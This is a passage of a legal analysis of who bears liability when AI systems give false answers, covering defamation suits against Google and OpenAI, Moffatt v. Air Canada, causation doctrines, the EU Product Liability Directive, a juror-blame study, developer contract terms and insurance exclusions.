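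Google relied on *Walters* and on its own warnings to users. The judge distinguished *Walters* mainly because the Georgia court had decided it after seeing the evidence. She didn't know what Google's warnings said, where they appeared or who saw them. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that the reader believed the statement. Starbuck alleges that two people approached him about what they had read, and one of them seemed to believe it.

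Google assumed, for this motion only, that an AI system's output can be defamatory. The judge therefore took no position on whether such claims are viable, and Google can still contest the point.

### Wolf River Electric: cancelled contracts

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may have the evidence of harm that Walters lacked. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that the company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. According to the complaint, former customers said Google searches had led them to believe that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, although no government had ever sued it.

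The company and four of its officers sued Google in March 2025. Their complaint alleges that none of the pages cited in the AI Overview reported such a lawsuit, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*. If that is right, the facts closely resemble those in Munich. Wolf River could make the same comparison between the summary and the linked pages, but in Minnesota it would be evidence that the summary was false and possibly that Google was careless, because an American court wouldn't hold Google liable without some fault.

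So far, the litigation has been about which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court, and in January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that Google had done so too late. The plaintiff had served the lawsuit on 14 March 2025 with a letter putting its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. The ruling makes a trial in state court more likely but does not decide anything about the overview itself.

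If the court treats Wolf River as a private company rather than a public figure, Wolf River may need to prove only negligence. An internal Google test that had revealed similar fabrications would then help its case, even if nobody at Google had heard of Wolf River. Wolf River could also use the customers' accounts to answer two of the points that defeated Walters, because these customers believed what they read and acted on it.

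A federal case in Illinois raises a similar issue for an individual. Google's AI Overview allegedly described a man as a convicted drug offender serving a life sentence for several murders. Google's motion to dismiss was pending in November 2025, according to *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (Mealey's, 2025).

### Section 230: whose content is it?

American internet companies have a defence that could end cases like these before anyone examines fault. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". A social network is therefore generally not liable for a user's defamatory post. The protection covers only other people's content, and the Act counts anyone who is even partly responsible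 for creating or developing the information as a content provider.

None of the American rulings described here decides whether an AI answer is other people's content. The court decided *Walters* on other grounds, and in *Starbuck*, Google based its motion on publication, actual malice and damages.

The argument for protection is that a language model answers a user's question by recombining text that others wrote. Courts have long protected automated search results, even misleading ones. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search excerpt joined the end of an entry about indecency with a child to the name of a man whose unrelated case came next on the page. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google. That excerpt could have given readers much the same false impression as the Munich overview.

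The excerpt, however, consisted of words from the page, whereas an AI summary consists of sentences composed by the company's own system. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting and analysing other people's content, and so might fall outside the protection. His remark was not a ruling, but it fits the wording of the Act, since a company that builds and runs the model is at least partly responsible for the sentences it generates.

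Many courts ask whether the company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court gave the example of an editor who removes the word "not" from a message saying that someone "did not steal the artwork". The editor loses the protection because the edit turned an innocent message into a libel.

Under this test, the kind of error could decide the case. If an overview repeats a false accusation from a web page almost word for word, the company can argue that it added nothing unlawful. If the model drops a "not" or merges two companies, it has supplied the harmful part itself. An invented accusation is the clearest case, because there is no other content provider. A company seeking the protection would have reason to save the retrieved passages and show that they contained the claim.

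That would partly reverse the usual incentives. A search company would benefit from proof that its model had accurately repeated a false source, while the injured person would want proof that the model had made the statement up. The injured person could then sue the company even if the original page's author was anonymous or bankrupt.

The insurer could not use this defence for its burst-pipe answer. The 2023 policy was its own document, so the insurer provided the information whichever component went wrong.

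### Moffatt v. Air Canada: a company and its own customer

The closest case to the insurer's is a small one from Canada. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page on the same website stating that the airline didn't give the reduction after travel. Moffatt travelled and then applied, but the airline refused him the reduction.

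British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled in his favour in February 2024. It found negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that causes a financial loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. The tribunal held that Air Canada had a duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and had failed to take that care.

Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have followed the link, because he had no reason to think one part of the site was more accurate than another. The Munich court later reasoned similarly about links.

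Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal could not tell whether the error came from an old document, a bad search or a language model, or whether an outside vendor had supplied the software. It didn't need to know, because the airline had chosen to answer customers' questions with a chatbot and owed its customer the same care however it produced the answers.

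The trade press article *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers as making businesses pay for invented answers that sound like company policy. That is a fair description of Moffatt's case, but the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and OpenAI's victory over Walters shows that a false answer alone doesn't make a company liable. Moffatt was also a customer asking a company about its own rules, whereas Walters took no part in the conversation between OpenAI and a sceptical editor.

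Under the tribunal's reasoning, the insurer would have a weak defence against its customer. She asked about her policy on the insurer's own service, and the link led to an official document that supported the wrong answer. The fact that the developer's model had ignored the date would not excuse the insurer.

But she would still have to show that the false answer cost her money. Moffatt recovered C$650.88, roughly the difference between what he paid and the bereavement fare, plus interest and fees. If the customer asked in March and would otherwise have bought the optional extra that covers burst pipes, her loss from a burst in April could be the whole repair bill, less the price of the extra. If the pipe had already burst in February, the answer came too late to change her cover. She would have lost only what she spent because of the answer, for example by hiring a more expensive plumber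 because she thought the insurer would pay.

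## Who should bear the loss when the cause cannot be proved

Suppose the insurer kept no logs and has since rebuilt its index. The customer has a screenshot of the false answer and a repair bill, but nobody can show whether the model copied the promise of cover from the 2023 policy or learned it in training. Normally, a claimant who can't prove what caused her loss bears it herself. Courts and legislatures have made exceptions, mostly for accidents involving guns, drugs and machinery. Some of these exceptions fit AI better than others.

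### Older rules for uncertain causes

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired at a quail, both carelessly shooting toward their companion, Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Summers couldn't prove whose pellet it was. California's Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof to the hunters and held both liable because neither could show that he had not caused the injury.

The missing logs leave the customer in a similar position, unable to prove whether the insurer's index or the developer's model caused the false statement. But Summers had proved that both hunters were careless, and courts apply the rule only when every possible culprit was careless. The customer can probably show that the insurer was careless to leave a superseded policy in the index. Proving that the developer was careless is much harder, because even if the model learned that most home policies cover burst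 pipes, that may be true. If the developer did nothing wrong, the burden of proof stays with the customer.

She may not need this rule to hold the insurer liable, though, because the tribunal in Moffatt's case held Air Canada liable without finding out which part of its chatbot had failed. Not knowing which part failed matters more if she sues the developer or the search vendor, or if the insurer tries to recover its money from them.

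*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved a larger group of possible culprits. Judith Sindell blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, many to the same formula, and she could not identify which one had made her mother's pills. California's Supreme Court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved it could not have made those pills.

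A business might want to have its loss divided by market share if several chatbots made the same false accusation and it couldn't tell which one its lost customers had used. But market share is a fair measure of risk only if the products are equally dangerous. Suppose chatbot A handles 60% of the relevant questions and makes the accusation in 10% of its answers, while chatbot B handles 40% and makes it in 30%. Out of every 100 questions, A gives 6 false answers and B gives 12. A gives a third of the false answers but would pay 60% of the loss.

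A court could instead use the number of false answers, provided someone had measured the error rates before the companies updated their models. This would be new, since courts have seldom extended market-share liability beyond DES, largely because other products vary too much between makers. The approach would suit suppliers of training data even less, because influence scores don't reliably measure how much each supplier's text affected a model.

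Sometimes the accident itself is evidence of carelessness. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The English court reasoned that barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless someone is careless, so the warehouse owner had to explain what had happened. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". The claimant usually has to show that such accidents rarely happen without carelessness and that the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm.

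A single false AI answer is weak evidence of this kind, because even carefully built models make mistakes. An assistant that gives the same false answer about the insurer's own policy 90% of the time is much more like the barrel, since a few tests would have revealed the problem. The insurer also does not run the model, which makes control harder to show. *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) relaxed the control requirement for a patient who woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. Because he had been unconscious, California's Supreme Court called on all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain the injury. The insurer's customer also had no way to see what went wrong, but the developer had no dealings with her, whereas the hospital staff had all been looking after the patient.

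### Dividing one loss among several parties

Joint and several liability lets an injured person collect the whole loss from any one of several responsible parties. In *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal* (1952), salt water from two companies' pipelines ran into a lake and killed the fish. Nobody could say which fish each company had killed, so the Texas Supreme Court allowed the lake's owner to claim the full loss from either company.

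The loss from a false promise of cover is just as hard to divide. If the insurer carelessly left the old policy in the index and the search vendor carelessly supplied a retriever with no filter for superseded documents, the customer could collect her whole loss from either company. The two companies could then use Shapley values to argue over their shares. The customer would still have to prove that each company she sues helped cause the loss and is legally responsible for it, because the rule only spares her from having to divide the loss between them.

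Comparative fault takes the claimant's own carelessness into account. American courts used to deny compensation to a claimant who was even slightly at fault, a rule called contributory negligence. In *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), California's Supreme Court replaced it with a rule that reduces compensation in proportion to the claimant's share of the fault. A few states keep the old rule, and many others deny compensation once the claimant's share reaches 50% or 51%.

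These rules can produce very different results from the same findings. Suppose the customer loses $10,000, and a jury assigns 10% of the fault to her for ignoring a warning, 60% to the insurer and 30% to the search vendor, which is bankrupt.

| Rule | What happens | Customer collects |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | Her 10% bars the whole claim | $0 |
| Comparative fault, each company pays only its own share | The vendor's $3,000 goes unpaid | $6,000 |
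| Comparative fault, unpaid share reallocated | She and the insurer absorb the vendor's share in the ratio 1 to 6 | $8,571 |
| Comparative fault with joint and several liability | The insurer pays the vendor's share as well | $9,000 |

The third row is not unusual. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that when one party can't pay, American law reallocates its share in proportion to fault much more often than it divides the share equally. They also cite a 2026 Colorado law on discrimination by automated decision systems, which divides responsibility among developers and deployers according to their relative fault. That law would apply to a false statement about insurance cover only if the statement also involved discrimination.

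### When people blame the AI itself

AB 316, a California statute in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. It would be an obstacle to Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame another person or company. The insurer could therefore blame the model's developer, but not the AI itself. The statute does not make anything easier to prove, so it would not make up for the customer's missing logs.

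Jurors may still blame the AI privately, and Nguyen and colleagues tested where that blame goes when the law doesn't let them assign it to the AI. They recruited 199 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform. Each person judged two of four stories, which involved a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. After learning that the AI wasn't a legal person, they divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned how the law turns fault into money and answered once more, with a calculator showing what each division would mean for the parties.

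In the first round, 69 of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. They did so mostly in the stories about the leak and the deleted data, which the researchers had written so that the company's system helped cause the harm.

Three participants divided the fault over the manuscript in the same way, giving 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, one of them moved its 15% to the company. Another raised the remaining shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company's share fell and the victim's more than doubled.

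Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) ended up putting some of the AI's share of the blame on the victim or the user instead of the company. That figure includes people who only scaled up the other shares. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for scaling, 26 of 95 answers (27%) still shifted extra fault to the victim or the user. The lower figure is better evidence that people change their minds about who is at fault. The higher figure matters to someone who thinks the company should answer for everything its AI does, as an employer answers for an employee.

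The weight-loss story is the closest to a case about a false statement. A man with kidney problems follows a plan that a friend got from an AI system, although the AI had recommended seeing a doctor. With the AI excluded from the calculation, participants assigned the victim 64.3% of the fault on average, more than the 50% the researchers had aimed for. If a jury reached that average and the injury was worth $100,000, the victim would collect at most $35,700 under comparative fault. He would collect nothing in a state that bars recovery for victims who are at least 50% at fault.

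Jurors rarely adjusted their findings to save a victim from such a bar. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a legal threshold after participants had learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 in a comparison group that had not learned about it. One participant lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the claim, and gave the same reasons as before. No single rule had a statistically detectable effect. Across all four rules that Nguyen and colleagues tested, taken together, outcomes that favoured the victim became 3.9 percentage points more common, with a 95% range of 0.3 to 7.6.

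The participants answered online, without hearing witnesses or lawyers or deliberating with other jurors, so real verdicts could differ. The study also does not cover how people would divide fault between a developer and a deployer, which the researchers regard mainly as a matter for contracts.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. If jurors put the AI's share on a user who can't pay, the victim could then collect that share from a careless company, but the rule would not help when the share moves to the victim alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers.

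### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), goes further than the American rules for some kinds of harm. It makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless, and it counts software as a product. The preamble to the adopted text, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), mentions AI systems and includes software that runs in the cloud.

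The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives the original wording, "after 9 December". The old directive covers only products from before 9 December, so products launched on that day would have fallen under neither directive. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap. An assistant already in service before 9 December stays under the old directive unless a later update changes it substantially.

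Member states have until 9 December to pass the necessary laws, and not all are ready. Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December, with no government bill before parliament. A directive binds governments rather than companies, so an injured Austrian generally can't rely on the new rules against a company until Austria adopts them. Austrian courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

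#### Who is liable

The insurer would probably count as the manufacturer of its assistant, even though it bought the model. Under Article 4, a manufacturer includes anyone who has a product made, puts their own name on it or develops it for their own use. Simply using someone else's AI is different. Januschewsky thinks, for example, that a tax adviser would not become a manufacturer by drafting letters with ChatGPT.

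The manufacturer of the whole product is liable for a defective component it built in, and so is the component's maker. If the maker is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can collect full compensation from any of them. A company that has paid may then have a claim against the others under national law.

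The model's developer would have a useful defence in a case like the insurer's. Under Article 11, a component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the final product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. The developer could cite an instruction for the model to follow the retrieved document whatever its date. Another party's contribution, such as the developer's, does not reduce what the insurer owes the injured person, but the injured person's own carelessness can reduce it.

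#### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. One way the directive makes this easier is by letting the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. According to the preamble, the company may also have to create documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. For example, it could have to produce a readable account of which passages the assistant retrieved, instead of raw logs.

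If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Under the preamble, such breaches include a product's inability to keep logs that the law requires, which will give the AI Act's logging duties more force once they apply. An obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle exploding in normal use, leads to the same presumption. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

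Article 10(4) is the provision best suited to AI. It applies when proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for instance because the technology is complex. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. According to the preamble, she does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes the link hard to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

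"Likely" is still a real requirement, and two common arguments would not settle whether it is met. A test showing that a better model gives the right answer would not be enough to prove a defect, because under Article 7 a product is not defective solely because a better one exists. A company, for its part, can't make a defective product safe just by warning people about it, so a notice that the assistant may make mistakes would count for less here than OpenAI's warnings did against Walters.

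#### Losses the directive leaves out

These advantages would not help the insurer's customer, because Article 6 does not cover her kind of loss. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the claimant did not use professionally. Under the preamble, pure economic loss, meaning lost money that doesn't result from one of those kinds of damage, should not by itself lead to liability. The burst pipe, not the assistant, damaged the customer's house. The assistant's false answer cost her an insurance payment, which is pure economic loss.

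The result would be different if the assistant had told her she could safely thaw a frozen pipe with a blowtorch and the house had burned down. Her claim would then be for damaged property.

Even then, the insurer could argue that the fault lay in information, which the preamble says is not a product. In *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021), under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to apply grated horseradish to painful joints for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice injured her skin. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the claimant could argue that the defect was in the software that generated the text. The new directive treats AI systems as products because of the damage they can cause when they run, so this seems the better reading when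 the chatbot invents the advice. It is less clear when the chatbot accurately repeats the newspaper.

Most victims of the false statements in the court cases would get nothing. Moffatt lost the price difference on a ticket and Wolf River says it lost contracts, but neither kind of loss is covered. Damage to reputation isn't covered either. Only natural persons can claim, which also excludes Wolf River and the Munich publishers because they are companies. Someone who developed a diagnosed psychological illness because an AI answer falsely gave them a criminal record might have a claim, but would still have to show that the system lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect.

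The directive's ban on contracting out of liability also does not cover lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the customer. It adds that the directive will make a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for harm to people but not for lost money. Claims for lost money therefore depend on national contract and negligence law, which the directive does not change.

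Indian law makes a similar distinction, according to *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026). The product liability part of the Consumer Protection Act does not count economic loss as "harm". A chatbot's false information about refunds could still count as a deficient service, unless the service was free. The Act has no rule for dividing liability among a model's developer, deployer and user.

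#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, a separate European Commission proposal from 2022, might have helped people who had lost only money. In certain circumstances, courts would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused the AI system's output. The directive covered fault-based claims under national law and did not set its own list of damage, so these people could have used the presumption wherever national law already allowed claims for financial loss.

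The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the parties supporting the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, disagreed in the European Parliament about whether to revive the proposal. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act.

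Neither side's best-known argument quite addresses the problem. The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, but it doesn't give an injured person a right to damages. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP who wants new liability rules, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home. The Product Liability Directive already covers an exploding charger, but not a false answer that costs someone money.

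### Who should pay

Legislators could decide in advance which party pays for a false AI statement, rather than help claimants prove its cause. The simplest choice is the company that presents the statement to the public. The injured person knows who that is and doesn't need its logs. The company chose to use AI, can test the product before release, and can look for another supplier. Nguyen and colleagues point out that holding companies liable for AI agents as they are for employees would also remove a reason to replace staff with software to avoid responsibility. The Munich court feared that people harmed by less obvious falsehoods would otherwise have nobody to sue.

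The objection is that this company may have to pay for errors it can't predict or prevent. A small shop that buys a closed model can't find a made-up claim that appears once in 10,000 answers. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn that strict liability would impede the use of AI agents if companies had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They have a stake in the argument because they are proposing a legal registry for AI agents as such a way, but the concern is reasonable. A shop without insurance might give up a useful assistant, or keep it and go bankrupt after one large claim, which would leave the injured person with nothing.

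This objection is much weaker for the burst-pipe answer, because the insurer wrote the policy and controlled the index, and the error was easy to find. There is a good case for making a company pay for false statements about its own products and terms, whatever the rule for rarer or less predictable mistakes.

#### The party that could prevent it most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. The idea suits cases with missing evidence because a court needs to know who could have prevented that type of error, and at what cost, but not which part failed in the particular case.

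Whether the insurer or the developer can prevent the error more cheaply depends on how many companies have the same problem. If deleting the old policy takes $100 of staff time and teaching the model to notice dates would cost the developer $2 million, the insurer should pay if it is the only company affected. But if 50,000 deployers would each have to spend $100, their precautions would cost $5 million in total, and the developer's repair would be cheaper. A court that looks at one customer's claim could easily miss this.

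Courts would also have to estimate what a repair would have cost and how well it would have worked, often from evidence that only the developer has. And preventing an error may take effort from more than one company. If the insurer bears every loss from outdated documents, the developer has less reason to build a model that notices them, unless its customers demand one. Assigning the loss to whoever could best have prevented the error works better for types of error where that party is obvious, such as old documents in a company's own index, than as a test for each new case.

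#### The developer

Developers are the natural party to bear losses from errors that many deployers share. They know their models' weaknesses, and one repair can protect every customer. Their training choices appear to affect how often a model guesses when it should decline to answer. A large developer can also spread the cost. In *Escola* (1944), a case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, Justice Roger Traynor argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and pass the cost on to the public in its prices, while an injured person may be ruined.

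Making developers pay for everything would give deployers too little reason to be careful. An insurer, for example, could leave its index full of old policies if it knew the developer would cover the loss. The developer can't inspect every customer's documents, so it might raise prices for all of them or refuse to supply businesses where mistakes are expensive. Small developers would suffer most, especially those whose models other people modify and run.

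Article 12 of the EU directive deals with part of this problem by letting a manufacturer waive, by contract, its right of recourse against a micro or small enterprise that supplied defective software. The waiver doesn't affect the injured person's rights. The article doesn't help a small deployer that buys from a large developer, and that deployer may have to negotiate an indemnity instead.

#### Each party according to its control

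In October 2026, Hilbert proposed dividing responsibility across five layers of human decisions: choosing what the system should optimise, training it, deploying it for a particular purpose, prompting it and monitoring the results. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The developer chooses the shape of the die, and so the odds, but not which side comes up. Under his proposal, the more specific a party's intentions about the output, the more responsibility it bears.

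An advantage of this approach is that it can use evidence that may exist even when the logs for a particular answer do not. Contracts, system instructions and test reports show what each party decided and knew. In the insurer's case, the developer built a general model, the insurer set it up to answer questions about its own policies, and the customer asked an ordinary question, so most of the responsibility would fall on the insurer.

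The proposal ranks the parties but gives no formula for their shares, and the juror study suggests that people find it much easier to rank fault than to measure it. When one party had a greater duty or ability to prevent the harm, participants gave it at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons. When two parties were alike in both respects, participants gave them shares within ten points of each other only 37% of the time. A rule based on each party's control could therefore lead to very different shares of the loss in similar cases.

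It might also favour developers of general-purpose models. A company that makes a model for general use has no specific intention about burst pipes, even though it may be the only party that can correct the model's tendency to ignore dates. Hilbert's emphasis on foreseeable risks would limit that advantage, but the injured person would have to prove what the developer could foresee. He recognises this difficulty and suggests presuming a defect when a system causes a foreseeable type of harm. The company would then have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

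#### The user who failed to check

Sometimes a user can prevent the loss more easily than anyone else. For example, a customer whose assistant says she is already covered could call the insurer before declining an optional extra. Unlike the developer, she knows how much depends on the answer. If she could always recover her full loss, she would have less reason to call. Riehl's check in the *Walters* case took less than two hours and prevented any harm.

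But checking helps only if it would reveal the error. The insurer's customer could have followed the link, but the 2023 policy would have confirmed the false answer. If companies could rely on users to check, they would also save money by checking less themselves, and thousands of customers would repeat work that the insurer could do once.

The argument fails altogether when the user and the victim are different people. Starbuck could not check what a chatbot was telling strangers about him. Reducing his compensation because those strangers were credulous would punish him for their mistake. Comparative fault makes more sense for careless users than making them bear the whole loss, though the weight-loss story suggests that jurors may already be hard on them.

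#### An insurance fund

A common fund could compensate people without anyone deciding which company caused the loss. Hilbert describes several models. The American vaccine fund collects a tax on every dose, and about 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government does not conclude that the vaccine caused the injury. Nuclear operators contribute to a shared insurance pool. Under the American superfund law on polluted land, those who contributed to the pollution pay for the clean-up, and any who claim to owe less must prove it. The EU directive also allows national schemes to compensate people when nobody is liable or the liable companies have no money, preferably without public revenue.

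A fund paid for by a small levy on AI answers would suit small deployers, who would pay a predictable amount each year instead of risking one ruinous claim. It would also help a customer whose insurer had gone out of business. But if every company paid the same rate, none would save money by reducing its errors. The fund could charge more for products with higher measured error rates, although companies would then have a reason to perform well on the test instead of in ordinary use.

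Deciding which losses to pay would be harder than for vaccines. Vaccine injuries are rare and leave medical records, whereas false AI answers are common and many do no harm. The fund would still need proof that the statement was false, that someone relied on it and that this cost the claimant money, and a libel victim's loss is hard to value in money. The fund could cover only physical injury, but that would exclude the insurer's customer, as the directive does. Hilbert treats such funds as a complement to liability for fault, so an insurer that had ignored a complaint in January would still be liable for doing so.

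## Settling responsibility among the companies involved

Once the insurer has paid its customer, it may try to recover part of the money from the developer. This is a recourse claim, in which a party that has paid the injured person seeks money from others who share responsibility. The insurer's duty to its customer came from their dealings with each other, but what the developer owes the insurer depends mostly on the contract between them.

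Many legal systems also let a company that has paid more than its share claim a contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage. To do so, the insurer would have to prove that the developer was itself liable to the customer, which is as hard for the insurer as it would be for her. The contract may limit such a claim too.

A dispute over ordinary software shows how much the contract matters. In July 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike disrupted airlines around the world. Delta sued CrowdStrike for hundreds of millions of dollars, and Hopkins and colleagues cite the case as a warning for AI. CrowdStrike replied that its contract limited its liability to less than $10 million. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, which can override such a limit.

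### What developers promise their business customers

Large developers sell access to their models on standard terms. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a particular kind of claim.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | No promise; the customer must warn its users to check facts | No promise; the customer alone must judge accuracy |
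| Promise about performance | None | The service will match its documentation in all material respects |
| Limit on liability | Fees from the previous 12 months | Payments in the 12 months before the event |
| Main exceptions to the limit | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct |
| Developer's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims related to its inputs or data, or to certain forbidden uses | Claims related to its applications or content, or to use in breach of the agreement |

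OpenAI has since issued a version dated 1 January 2026. It keeps the 12-month limit and the intellectual property indemnity, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary.

If a publisher sued the insurer because the assistant had reproduced its text, either developer would generally take over the defence and pay any judgment. If a policyholder sued because the assistant's answer was false, neither indemnity would apply. Even the protection against copyright claims has conditions. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, it doesn't apply if the customer disabled or ignored relevant citation, filtering or safety features, or combined the output with another company's products. Google, Microsoft and IBM had introduced similar intellectual property protection by the end of 2023, with exclusions and generally not for users of free versions,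 according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.

A developer can estimate its copyright risk because it chooses its training data. Its risk from false statements is harder to estimate because it can't see which documents a customer will give the model or how much money will depend on an answer. This is a reason to treat the two risks differently, but it is weaker for a flaw in the model itself, such as a tendency to ignore dates, which the developer can study better than any customer.

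The customer's indemnity could even reverse the expected claim, leaving the insurer to compensate the developer. If the policyholder sued Anthropic directly as the developer, Anthropic could ask the insurer to cover the claim because it related to data the insurer had supplied, the 2023 policy. OpenAI's indemnity is broader and includes claims related to any application the customer has built, so it would probably cover the whole assistant. Anthropic's customers don't have to pay to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement.

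The warning that Anthropic requires can also pass through several companies. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software contracts in which the vendor repeats the warning to its own customers. Such a warning may give the insurer little protection against a claim by a policyholder who asked about her own policy. But if the insurer omitted the warning, it would breach its contract with Anthropic and weaken its recourse claim.

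OpenAI's promise that its service will match its documentation gives the insurer a slightly stronger argument. If the documentation stated that the model could tell current documents from superseded ones, the insurer could argue that OpenAI broke this promise, though a false answer alone would not be enough. OpenAI must also notify the customer when an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer may then end the contract, but that does little to help an insurer whose own customers have already relied on wrong answers.

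The limit on liability matters most when an error affects many people. Suppose the insurer paid the developer $40,000 over the past year and then pays 50 customers $10,000 each in compensation. If the companies divided the loss according to the Shapley values calculated earlier, the developer's share would be about $2,160 per customer, or $108,000 in total, but the limit would reduce that to $40,000. With only one customer, the limit would make no difference, and the insurer's problem would be that the developer had never promised an accurate answer.

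Courts don't enforce every limit on damages. California law governs Anthropic's terms for customers outside Europe, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury. Selling a model that overlooks dates falls far short of wilful injury. Both developers also send most disputes to private arbitration, so few rulings on these terms are likely to become public.

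A large insurer may be able to negotiate better terms. Smaller companies have less chance, because only a few developers make the leading models and switching can mean rebuilding and retesting a product. Hopkins and colleagues argue that this lack of competition lets developers impose terms that leave their customers with the legal risk.

### Insurance against AI errors

The insurer in the example also buys insurance against its own mistakes. The relevant policy would normally be professional liability cover, which pays when a company's bad advice or service costs a client money. General liability cover is mainly for physical injury and property damage, but in the United States it usually includes defamation, so it would matter more to a company accused of libel than to one that misdescribed a policy.

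Older policies often don't mention AI, so they may cover AI errors that the insurer didn't account for in the premium. Some insurers now want to exclude those errors. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation, while a narrower one removes only defamation and similar wrongs. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has drafted a much wider exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which would remove cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI.

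An exclusion that broad would apply whichever component failed. If a clerk had read the 2023 policy to the customer over the telephone, professional liability cover would normally apply to the mistake. If the assistant gave her the same answer from the same page, the exclusion could remove that cover, even though the fault was an old document in the index.

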